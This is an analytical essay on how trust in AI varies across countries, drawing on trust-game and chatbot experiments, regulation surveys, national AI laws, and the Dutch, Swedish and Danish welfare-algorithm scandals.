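*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) also found that Japanese participants edited AI-written drafts slightly more than Americans did, and more when the style didn't suit them. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of a draft they kept, Americans scored 0.945 for a draft written in a direct style and 0.937 for an indirect one. Japanese participants scored 0.904 for the indirect draft, which is closer to Japanese habits, and 0.869 for the direct one. Someone who keeps 90% of a draft may still have read every word of it, so these scores measure reliance better than they measure checking.

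### Cooperating with AI for money

Economic games test trust by making it costly. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who each played one of two games against a human or an AI, with 604 Americans from an earlier study.

In the Trust game, the first player can stop, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Passing the decision is an act of trust, and it earns the first player more on average than stopping if the chance of fair treatment is above 43%, because 0.43 × 70 is about 30.

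Japanese and American first players trusted the AI about equally, with 79% in Japan and 78% in the United States passing the decision to it. The AI was programmed to repay trust as often as human players in the same country did, which was 66% of the time in Japan and 75% in the United States. Trusting the AI was therefore justified, since players who did so earned an average of about 46 points in Japan and 53 in the United States, compared with the safe 30.

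When the AI went first and trusted the human, 56% of second players in Japan repaid it with the fair split, compared with 34% in the United States. Americans repaid other humans 75% of the time, more than twice as often as they repaid the AI. Japanese players repaid other humans 66% of the time, and the difference from their rate with the AI was small enough to be due to chance.

The second game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, showed a similar but weaker pattern. Both players choose at the same time, and each does better by cheating, no matter what the other does. Japanese players cooperated with the AI and with humans almost equally often (42% and 41%), while Americans cooperated with the AI 36% of the time and with humans 49%. Japanese players who had taken advantage of an AI also felt guiltier about it than Americans who had done so (2.5 versus 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

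The Japanese players treated the AI more fairly than the Americans did, and people often cite results like this as signs that the Japanese trust machines more. But the Japanese players were less likely to expect the AI to cooperate when it had the first move in the Trust game (70%, compared with 83%). For oversight, people's willingness to take a risk on an AI matters more than how fairly they treat it, and in this game that willingness didn't differ between the countries.

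### Whether stated trust predicts behaviour

According to Beltrão and colleagues, it is still uncertain how much a general tendency to trust technology affects what people do, because many personal, social and cultural factors intervene. Two recent experiments changed how people perceived a chatbot and then tested whether their behaviour changed too.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated how human-like it seemed at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.29 for people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If seeming human makes a chatbot seem trustworthy, this might explain why people in emerging economies trust AI more.

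A second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries counts against that explanation. The researchers gave some participants a chatbot with a human name, emojis, a warm manner and varying response times, and gave others a plain, factual one. People rated the warmer chatbot as more human-like and wrote longer messages to it. They then played a game that affected their pay, in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. The two groups entrusted almost exactly the same amount.

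Results for individual countries varied more. The more human-like chatbots raised Brazilians' stated trust in AI, and one version lowered it among Japanese participants. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues mention no matching change in the points that people in either country entrusted. But each version had only about 100 participants per country, too few to detect a small effect, and the conversations were about everyday subjects such as food.

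Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether a chatbot's stated nationality affects its influence. They asked 403 American adults for their opinion on government surveillance or on social media, then introduced them to a new chatbot described as either American or Chinese. Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the participant's opinion for three rounds.

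Participants who believed the chatbot was Chinese trusted its honesty and good intentions less, by about 0.26 standard deviations, but thought it just as competent. After the conversation, participants' average position had moved towards the chatbot's, from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale. Those who believed it was Chinese moved about as far as the others, despite trusting it less.

This is good evidence that distrust gives little protection against a persuasive chatbot, but it doesn't show that distrust gives none. The study could reliably detect only differences in persuasion of about 0.28 standard deviations or more. The difference in trust was slightly smaller than that, so the study could have missed a modest effect of distrust. It also had no group that answered twice without talking to a chatbot. Participants all had to start on one side of the midpoint, and some would probably have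 moved towards it on a second answer anyway.

The type of trust may matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues found that, among people who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those who thought it competent moved further towards its position, while those who trusted its intentions moved less. They had not predicted this pattern and found it in only one of four groups, so it may not replicate. If it does, a single score combining both kinds of trust could hide effects that cancel out.

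These experiments suggest that a country's trust score is a weak predictor of how its people will act on AI's advice. They aren't a very direct test of the pessimists' prediction about checking, because participants can typically see that they are being tested and lose only pennies for a wrong answer. An office worker who has accepted a hundred good summaries from the same tool may behave quite differently with the next one.

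### Perceived risk and confidence in institutions

The other half of the prediction is that trust makes AI seem less dangerous. Studies of nuclear power and gene technology found a link between trust and lower perceived risk, though usually a modest one.

GZERO Media reports that just over a third of the people in Public First's 15-country poll of June 2026 ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The most common fears included losing jobs, misuse by criminals and others, and loss of human control over advanced AI. Respondents in the United States and Canada were, on balance, the most pessimistic about whether AI will improve society. Those in Nigeria were the most optimistic, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil.

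According to Stanford HAI, Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical about both. But optimism depends on expected benefits as well as risks, so more optimistic people may not see less risk. In the Melbourne survey, Indians saw as much risk in AI as the far less trusting Finns did, and Colombians saw more.

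Chinese researchers use the term "vigilant trust" for trusting AI while still seeing its risks. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), which uses a nationally representative survey in China, questions the common assumption that trust makes people accept AI by reducing the risks they see. For example, a person might rely on a navigation app because it saves time, while knowing that it sometimes sends drivers down closed roads. If many people trust AI in this way, high trust in a country would be a poor sign of complacency.

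Trust in government and the feeling of losing control can rise together. In an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about governments using AI successfully trusted government more, by about 0.36 standard deviations, but also felt a greater loss of control, by about 0.25. In a second experiment, people read that government might come to depend on AI, or that its decisions would be hard to contest or assess. The feeling of losing control rose from 4.1 out of 7 when human officials did the work to about 5.4 with AI, and trust in institutions fell.

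In these experiments, control means citizens' control over public decisions, not humanity's control over advanced AI. Still, a good result from a government system can lead people to trust it without making them feel safe.

Which institution people trust also matters. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of American survey data, found that trust in government, trust in the AI industry and trust in AI itself are distinct attitudes. Someone may think AI is dangerous because she distrusts the companies but feel reasonably safe because she trusts the regulator, and averaging her two answers would make her look indifferent.

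### Why individuals can't stand in for countries

Even if people who trust AI more see less risk in it, people in countries with higher average trust won't necessarily see less risk on average. Inferring a pattern among countries from a pattern among individuals is as unsafe as drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which is known as the ecological fallacy.

Suppose people in two countries rate the risk of AI from 0 to 10. In country A, 30% of people trust AI, and in country B, 70% do.

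| | Share who trust AI | Risk seen by those who trust it | Risk seen by those who don't | Country's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 4 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Country B | 70% | 6 | 8 | 6.6 |

In both countries, people who trust AI see two points less risk than people who don't. Yet average perceived risk is higher in country B, where trust is more common. In country B, the 70% who trust AI rate its risk at 6 and the other 30% rate it at 8, for an average of 6.6. In country A, the 30% who trust AI rate its risk at 4 and the other 70% rate it at 6, for an average of 5.4.

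People in country B see more risk on average than people in country A, even though more of them trust AI. This is because something raises everyone's sense of risk in country B by two points, whether or not they trust AI. It might be a recent scandal, better reporting of AI failures or government warnings. Trusting people see two points less risk than others, so the extra 40 percentage points of them lower country B's average by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which leaves it 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 points above country A's.

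Among people in the same country, those who trust AI perceive two points less risk than those who don't. But on a line drawn through the two countries' averages, perceived risk rises by three points as the share of trusting people goes from none to all (1.2 / 0.4 = 3). A researcher who saw only the averages would conclude that trust makes people more worried, although the line describes only how countries differ.

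Real surveys show a similar reversal for awareness of AI. Within most countries, people who are more aware of AI tend to be more excited about it, but countries with higher awareness tend to be more worried. Wealth could shift whole countries in the same way. Economics Observatory describes a study of 14,000 workers in 31 countries that found people in more developed countries were less optimistic about AI's economic impact.

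Researchers can avoid the mistake by measuring trust and behaviour in the same people, in many countries, and estimating the two relationships separately. Horowitz and Kahn's data would allow a first attempt, since the data include both trust in AI and the rate at which people followed an algorithm. But they cover only nine countries, so a correlation between countries would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had the same problem with ten countries. They found a correlation of 0.52 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and how human-like its people found the chatbot, but couldn't rule out chance.

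## Whether trusting countries want and pass fewer AI rules

In the Melbourne survey, 86% of Finns agreed that AI needs regulation, the highest share of the 47 countries, and 48% of Indians agreed, the lowest. The 2010 model, in which distrust of other people creates demand for rules, predicts the opposite, because Finns are among the most trusting people in the world and Indians are not. The results fit the model better if it is applied to trust in AI, since Finns trust AI least and Indians are among those who trust it most.

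### Public demand for rules

Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people across the 47 countries think AI regulation is necessary and 17% think it isn't. India was the only country without a majority in favour. Besides the countries at the extremes, the table also includes China, Australia and the United States. The figures for China and Australia come from separate KPMG summaries (2025), and the US figure comes from TechRepublic's *State of AI in America*.

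| Country | Say AI needs regulation | Average trust in AI, out of 7 | Say current safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 86% | 3.2 | 23% |
| Australia | 77% | 3.6 | 30% |
| United States | 72% | 3.8 | 29% |
| China | 63% | 5.0 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 57% | 4.8 | 68% |
| India | 48% | 5.2 | 73% |

Across these six countries, demand for AI rules falls as trust in AI rises, with a correlation of about −0.95. This figure overstates the link because Finland, the Emirates and India were included in the table for their extreme scores.

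Confidence in companies follows the same pattern. More than 90% of people in India and China have at least moderate confidence that big technology companies will develop and use AI in the public's interest, compared with 46% to 60% in the United States and Australia. People who expect companies to behave well have less reason to want rules, so this part of the evidence fits the model.

The question about regulation doesn't ask whether people want more rules than they have, although TechRepublic reported the American result that way. An Indian who thinks the existing rules are enough might answer that AI doesn't need regulation, or that it does, meaning the rules it already has.

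The second weakness is that some people tend to agree with any statement. Gillespie and colleagues report that 71% of people in a group of 17 countries wanted regulation, but the average answer was only 2.6, which is too low to fit 71% agreement on a five-point or seven-point scale. Respondents may therefore have rated the opposite statement, that AI doesn't need regulation, and the researchers may have reversed the results afterwards. If so, the tendency to agree would make Indians look less keen on rules than they are. If respondents instead rated a statement that AI needs regulation, the tendency would make Indians look keener than they are, and the true gap between India and Finland would be even larger than 38 points.

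People in emerging economies are more likely to think there is too much regulation of AI (38%, compared with 20% in advanced economies). This was the majority view in only four countries: India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But 83% of people weren't aware of any law or policy on AI in their country, and awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Opinions about whether the safeguards are adequate must therefore rest largely on a general impression of government and business.

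Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024. Average trust in AI fell from 4.3 to 4.0, but 71% wanted regulation in both years. If lower trust increased demand for rules, that share should have risen. The fall in trust was small, so this doesn't rule out a link, but it makes a strong one unlikely.

### Innovation or protection

Google and Ipsos asked people to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and using regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Globally, 58% chose advancing these fields and 41% chose protecting industries, according to Stanford HAI.

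Across the 21 countries in both surveys, average trust in AI had almost no correlation (about −0.1) with the share of people choosing innovation over protection. Nigerians trust AI most and favoured innovation by 71% to 29%, but Indians trust it almost as much and favoured protection by 54% to 46%. The Japanese trust AI far less than either, and 67% of them favoured innovation.

India therefore ranks last in one survey for wanting AI regulated and first in the other for preferring protective regulation to innovation. The two questions cover different things, and someone who sees no need for safety rules on a chatbot may still want the state to protect weavers or call-centre staff from AI. How countries rank on wanting AI rules depends heavily on which rules the pollster describes.

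### Trust in one's own government to regulate AI

How many AI rules people want or accept may also depend on whether they trust the body that would write them. In two surveys from spring 2025, Ipsos asked whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and Pew Research Center asked whether they trust their country to regulate it effectively.

| Country | Trust government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | Trust country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) |
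|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | not surveyed |
| India | 65% | 89% |
| Argentina | 61% | 33% |
| Germany | 49% | 70% |
| Sweden | 46% | 55% |
| South Korea | 46% | 55% |
| Japan | 32% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 44% |

The two surveys agree poorly, with a correlation of about 0.3 across the 21 countries they share. Argentina is well above the Ipsos average and near the bottom of Pew's list, while Germany is below the Ipsos average and near the top of Pew's list. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording, because a German can trust the country's courts and regulators without trusting the government of the day. The samples differ too, because Ipsos surveys people online, while Pew interviewed Germans by telephone and Argentines face to face.

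The United States has the lowest score of the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, but Greece, Argentina, Brazil, Italy and Japan score lower in Pew's. Even so, a newer Pew survey, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 67% of American adults don't trust the government to regulate AI and 59% don't trust companies.

High trust in the regulator doesn't always go with low demand for rules. Indians trust their regulator more than Australians and Americans trust theirs, and they want rules less, as the model predicts. But Australians trust their regulator more than Americans do in both surveys, and a larger share of them want rules.

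Trust in the regulator also partly reflects enthusiasm for AI. Pew found a link between the two in 19 of the 25 countries it surveyed. The link was strongest in Greece, where 51% of people who are mainly excited about AI trust their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who are mainly concerned. People who trust the regulator and want few rules may therefore hold both views because they like AI.

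### Differences within countries

If trust reduces demand for rules, the effect should appear within countries as well as between them. The groups that trust AI most seem to want fewer rules. Gillespie and colleagues found that 54% of people with high incomes think AI needs regulation, compared with 72% to 75% of people in other income groups. The share is 61% in the youngest age group and 79% among people aged 55 and over.

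But these figures pool all 47 countries, which can create a gap that exists in none of them. Suppose that 80% of people in country A and 50% in country B want AI rules, and that within each country rich and poor people want them at the same rate. Researchers survey 100 people in each country, including 10 high earners in A and 50 in B. Among the high earners, 8 + 25 = 33 out of 60 want rules, or 55%. Among the others, 72 + 25 = 97 out of 140 do, or 69%. Higher income appears to lower demand for rules by 14 points, although it has no effect in either country. The survey probably has a similar problem, because online panels in emerging economies recruit unusually affluent people.

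American data support that suspicion. In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic polling group, asked people in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. Stanford HAI reports that 41% said not far enough and 27% said too far. Among people with household incomes above $100,000, 44% said not far enough, compared with 35% of those with incomes below $30,000. In both groups, 29% said too far. So rich Americans are no keener on light regulation than poor ones, although poor ones are more often unsure.

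Within the United States, 51% of people aged 65 and over feared too little regulation and 16% feared too much, while adults under 30 were almost evenly divided (38% and 35%). Older people are also the most worried about AI, so this age gap fits the prediction.

Comparing Republicans with Democrats tests the effect of trust in the regulator more directly. In Pew's 2025 survey, Republicans were 18 points more likely to trust the country to regulate AI, but only five points less likely to fear too little regulation (40% against 45%). Some difference would be expected if people who trust the regulator want less regulation or are more satisfied with what they expect to get.

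A multilevel study, which separates differences between people from differences between countries, could test this properly. It would estimate an equation such as:

demand for rules = *a* + *w* × (person's trust − country's average trust) + *b* × (country's average trust)

Here *w* measures how much less a trusting person wants rules than a less trusting compatriot, and *b* measures how much less people in trusting countries want them, on average, than people in less trusting countries. The Melbourne survey has enough people and countries to estimate both. Gillespie and colleagues instead published a model that explains trust in AI and acceptance of it, using data pooled from every country. Aghion and colleagues estimated effects within countries, but for government intervention in general, and found that distrustful people wanted only slightly more of it.

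The causation may also run the other way, with rules increasing trust. In the Melbourne survey, 84% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use. South Koreans' average rating of their AI safeguards rose from 3.4 to 4.0 out of 7 between 2022 and 2024, the largest rise of the 17 countries, but their trust in AI stayed the same. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, while the second survey was under way, which was too late to explain most of the rise.

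### Five jurisdictions and their laws

Even where the public wants rules, legislators decide whether to pass them. The next table lists the trust scores and laws of five jurisdictions as of December 2026. The scores come from Gillespie and colleagues and from Ipsos, which has no 2025 figure for Denmark or China.

| Jurisdiction | Trust in AI, out of 7 | Trust government to regulate AI | Main binding rules on AI | Main enforcer |
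|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.3 | 81% | No general AI law; narrow rules, such as a ban on deepfakes of election candidates | Existing regulators |
| South Korea | 4.1 | 46% | AI Basic Act | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Denmark | 3.8 | No figure (46% in Sweden) | EU AI Act and a Danish law that applies it | Agency for Digital Government; European Commission for general-purpose models |
| China | 5.0 | No figure | Separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labelling | Cyberspace Administration of China |
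| United States | 3.8 | 31% | No general federal law; state laws, including California's and New York's on frontier developers | State attorneys general |

Singapore comes closest to what the model predicts. Singaporeans trust their government to regulate AI more than people in any other country Ipsos surveyed trust theirs, and the government relies mostly on voluntary guidance. It offers companies a model framework and a testing toolkit called AI Verify. Existing laws also apply, including the data protection act, and a 2024 law forbids fake videos of candidates during elections. Singaporeans seem fairly content with this, since 52% consider the safeguards adequate.

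South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and must manage risks and keep people in charge where AI makes high-impact decisions, for example in healthcare or lending. Developers of very large models have extra safety duties. But the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. Much of the act is about promoting the industry. The act is hard to place on a scale from few rules to many because it is broad but lightly enforced.

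Denmark, one of the most trusting societies in the world, has some of the strictest AI rules. It is covered by the EU AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In May 2025 the Danish parliament passed a law that made the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the body that runs the courts responsible for enforcement. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The act's heaviest obligations, on high-risk systems, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

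China contradicts the prediction most clearly. Its people report high trust in AI, and 69% call the safeguards adequate, but its government began to regulate AI earlier than most. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, on deepfakes in January 2023 and on generative AI in August 2023. Before launching a public chatbot that could influence opinion, a company has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The chatbot's output must reflect "core socialist values". Companies have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. These rules serve political control as well as safety, and public demand had little to do with them.

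The US Congress has passed no general AI law, although most Americans want regulation. States have acted instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. New York's governor signed it in December 2025, the same month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

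The combination of a distrustful American public and strong state laws fits the prediction less clearly than it seems, because the surveys asked about the national government, and Americans may trust their state more. The states that led on AI laws were also not the ones where people most wanted federal action. In the 50-state survey, New York had one of the highest shares of people who feared too much regulation (31%), while 36% feared too little. Missouri and Washington state had the highest share who feared too little, at 48%. These questions were about federal rules, so they are an imperfect guide to what New Yorkers wanted from their state government.

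### Rival explanations

Trust explains little of the difference between these five sets of laws. Singapore fits the prediction, China and Denmark go against it, and the other two could count either way. At least four other factors could explain the difference.

The first is EU membership. Denmark's main AI law also applies in Germany, where 70% of people trust their country to regulate AI, and in Greece, where 22% do. Because all EU countries share this law, adding the other 26 to the comparison would not give 26 more pieces of evidence about what makes a country regulate.

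Industrial policy may matter more than trust in Asia. Singapore wants to attract AI companies, which would explain its light rules, and South Korea wants to build its own, which would explain its small fines. But China also wants a strong AI industry, and it still makes companies register their chatbots.

Having leading developers at home could make a government more or less likely to regulate AI. It gives the government companies to regulate, but also a powerful lobby to deal with and a national champion to protect. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, passed the first American law on frontier developers. Congress has jurisdiction over the same companies but has not passed such a law.

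Legal tradition best fits the pattern of which countries have AI laws. Denmark, South Korea and China have national rules written specifically for AI and legal systems based mainly on codes and statutes. Singapore and the United States have no such general law, and both inherited English common law, in which judges develop much of the law case by case. But Japan also has a code-based system, and the AI law it passed in 2025 contains no penalties. Japan fits the trust explanation poorly too, because its people have almost as little faith in their government to regulate AI as Americans do, yet its AI law is one of the lightest of any rich country.

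With only five countries, a trait can easily match the pattern of AI rules perfectly by luck. Three of the five have national rules written for AI. There are ten ways to choose three countries out of five, so a trait that three countries share at random has a one in ten chance of matching exactly. If researchers try four such traits, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Statistical controls can't help, because a model that includes trust and four rival explanations has more unknowns than there are countries and would fit any set of laws perfectly. A simple correlation between trust and the strictness of the law would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and there is no agreed measure of strictness.

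Comparing EU countries could rule out some rival explanations, because they all apply the same AI Act. It required every member state to name its enforcement authorities by August 2025. Denmark passed its law to do so three months early, while many other governments missed the deadline. Researchers could check whether countries with more trusted institutions appointed their authorities sooner, gave them more staff and opened more investigations. Richer countries with better administrations would probably also do these things, and they tend to be the more trusting ones, but it would be much easier to separate trust from wealth and administration across 27 countries under one law than across five countries under five laws. The comparison would show how well trusting countries apply a shared law, but not whether their people would have chosen it.

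## How high-trust and low-trust countries handled failed government algorithms

Rules for AI protect people only if someone notices a failing system and can make its operators stop. Several European governments have used software to decide who gets a benefit or whom to investigate for fraud. Some of these systems failed, and the dates of failure and correction help test whether high-trust countries correct failures late, as pessimists expect, or early, as optimists expect.

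The Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark are high-trust countries, where well over half of people say that most people can be trusted. In the European Values Study from around 2017, the share was about four in ten in Spain and a quarter in France and Poland.

| System | Began | Who made the problem public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit checks | Harsh repayment demands from 2004, risk model from 2013 | The newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL, 2018 | Courts softened the repayment rule in 2019; compensation from 2020 |
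| Dutch SyRI | 2014 | Public from the start; campaigners sued in 2018 | Court ruled against it in February 2020 |
| Swedish parental benefit checks | 2013 | Lighthouse Reports and Svenska Dagbladet, November 2024 | Agency withdrew the model in mid-2025 |
| Danish benefit fraud models | After 2012 | Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, 2023; Amnesty International, November 2024 | Agency rejected the criticism |
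| Polish profiling of the unemployed | 2014 | The Panoptykon Foundation, 2015 | Tribunal ruled against it in 2018; government abolished it in 2019 |
| Spanish BOSCO | 2017 | The newsroom Civio, 2019 | Supreme Court ordered access to the code in 2025 |
| French family benefit scoring | About 2010 | La Quadrature du Net, Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports, 2023 | Campaigners went to court in 2024 |

### The Netherlands

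Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare allowance fraud and made them repay all the allowance they had ever received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 2013 a risk model helped choose which applications officials should check. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) reports that the tax office also used dual nationality as one criterion for selecting suspects.

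The software chose whom to check, but the financial ruin came mostly from officials' all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid €200 of her own share could owe the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). This partly supports the pessimists, though the excessive trust was between institutions rather than among the parents, many of whom appealed and lost. Judges relied on the tax office's reading of the law, and parliament relied on what ministers told it.

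Officials also hid evidence. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax office wrote a memo concluding that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. After a meeting in 2019, lower-ranking officials suggested leaving the memo out of the files so that it wouldn't turn up in answers to parliament or to information requests. Senior officials didn't object. The memo came out by chance in October 2020, after the MP Pieter Omtzigt asked questions.

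The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, after the facts became public. Parliament also held a second inquiry into how the scandal could have happened, and its report was the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024).

Redress has been slower and less accurate. The government promised each victim €30,000, but many parents were still waiting for effective compensation in early 2024 (Dutch News, *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024). Social workers had also taken between 2,000 and 3,000 children from affected families (Dutch News, *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price*, 2025). A committee that spoke to 35 of the children and 61 parents concluded that earlier help would have kept all of those children out of care. The participants had volunteered, so the same may not be true of every family.

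Some of the compensation also went to people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) describes a newspaper investigation that found at least 20,000 such recipients, which at €30,000 each comes to €600 million. The state had treated honest parents as cheats for years, then paid compensation with too few checks while genuine victims were still waiting.

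The Dutch courts did much better with SyRI (System Risk Indication). The system, introduced in 2014, combined data from several government bodies to flag people for fraud investigations, mostly in poor neighbourhoods. The state kept the risk model secret and didn't tell people it had flagged them. Parliament approved the system with little debate, although official advisers had criticised the plans.

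Privacy groups, the largest Dutch trade union federation and several citizens sued over SyRI, an anti-fraud system (Jacobson, 2020, *Dutch anti-fraud system violates human rights, court rules*). In February 2020, The Hague District Court found that the SyRI legislation breached the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The government did not appeal.

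The claimants could challenge the law itself because it was public, even though the model was secret. This meant they didn't have to prove that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Parents accused of childcare fraud had to fight one case at a time, without knowing why the tax office had picked them. The SyRI ruling did not end this kind of profiling. The series page for Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines* lists later local investigations into digital profiling of poor and minority neighbourhoods in the Netherlands.

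### Sweden

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays parents who stay home with a sick child. From 2013, it used a machine-learning model to score applicants, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Applicants didn't know that an algorithm had flagged them, and the agency could delay their payments while it investigated.

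Official bodies recognized the danger long before the public did. *Sweden's Suspicion Machine*, the original investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, lists three warnings. In 2016 a government committee on privacy called the practice "citizen profiling". In 2018 the inspectorate that supervises the agency (ISF) concluded that the model did not treat applicants equally. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. The agency rejected the ISF's conclusion and kept using the model.

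The agency refused journalists' first request for documents, in October 2021, and nearly all of the dozens that followed. As a test, they asked for information it had already published in its annual reports, and it called that confidential too. Lighthouse Reports had sent such requests in nine countries and found the Swedish agency by far the least transparent, although Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws. Under the same law, the ISF eventually released the dataset behind its 2018 report, which the agency had refused to hand over.

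The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, of whom the model picked 5,082 and the agency picked 1,047 at random. The random group shows how often different kinds of people make mistakes, without the model's influence on who gets checked. Women made no more mistakes than men, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistake, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a woman as a man, and 2.4 times as likely to flag someone with a foreign background as someone with a Swedish one. For people without a degree or with below-median incomes, the ratio was more than three.

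The model was right 1.2 times as often when it flagged people with a foreign background as when it flagged people with a Swedish background, so an agency interested only in finding mistakes could defend checking the first group more. But people with a foreign background were still overrepresented among those it flagged, compared with the mistakes they made in the random sample. The agency could not use the same defence for women, because the model was slightly less accurate for them than for men. These figures cover one model in one year and don't distinguish honest mistakes from fraud.

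The agency later designed its own fairness test, but it was too weak to catch the problem. A group failed the first step only if its share among flagged people was double or half its share in the random sample, or differed by more than 30 percentage points. Groups that passed got no further check. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, the model passed. Under these limits, it could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass.

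The agency justified its secrecy by the scale of fraud, but its estimate of that scale was also weak. Its staff checked a random sample of applications and counted every one with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, without finding out whether the parent had meant to cheat. By that definition, nearly a quarter of applications with mistakes were fraudulent, but with a threshold of four days the figure would have been just over 6%.

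The article brought a much faster response than the earlier official warnings. It appeared in November 2024, and Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. IMY's opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), lists the article among the reasons. In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY then closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been legal, because the processing it wanted to examine had ended (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

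The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI rules, and that it now gets absence data from employers. The timing suggests that the inquiry also influenced the decision. Because the inquiry was closed, parents whom the model had wrongly flagged got no ruling they could use to claim redress.

The agency still uses risk profiles for other benefits. Försäkringskassan's report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), describes one that compares sick pay with employers' wage reports, and a pilot aimed at the 8% of people who, by the agency's estimate, account for 80% of deliberate wrong payments. The agency also acknowledges that the EU's ban on social scoring limits what data such profiles may use, and that staff tend to follow a system's output uncritically.

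Sweden's national audit office examined seven agencies, including this one, and found that they respond well to complaints but rarely check on their own initiative whether their decisions discriminate (Riksrevisionen, *Etnisk diskriminering*, 2026). The agencies could name only two cases of proven ethnic discrimination from 2015 to 2025. But people can't complain about a model they have never heard of, so a small number of complaints is poor evidence that the models are fair. The government accepted the finding and told the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies look for such risks, according to its formal reply to parliament (Regeringen).

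Swedish officials can find visible faults themselves. *Sweden*, an article by Wills for the research group AlgorithmWatch, describes a system at the public employment service that wrongly stopped payments to unemployed people. Staff investigated after noticing that it wasn't producing the letters they expected. They found that 10% to 15% of its decisions were probably wrong, and the public broadcaster later reported the problem. Optimists expect this kind of internal detection in a trusting country. The parental benefit model's faults were harder to notice because the investigations it prompted looked routine.

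### Denmark

Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, created in 2012, merges data on millions of residents, including their income, health, citizenship and housing, and uses models to select people for fraud checks. By 2019 it was reportedly using about 60 such models (Amnesty International, *Coded Injustice*, 2024). One screens for "unusual" living arrangements, and another scores the strength of people's ties to foreign countries. Amnesty argues that such criteria single out migrants, people with disabilities and people on low incomes.

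The system grew with little resistance. The head of its data unit increased the number of state databases she could use from three to nine, according to a Lighthouse Reports and WIRED investigation republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Amnesty then researched the system for two years, until April 2024. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that Amnesty's research drew on earlier published reports, including one by the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Some information about the models was therefore public before 2024, although few of the people they scored could have known about them.

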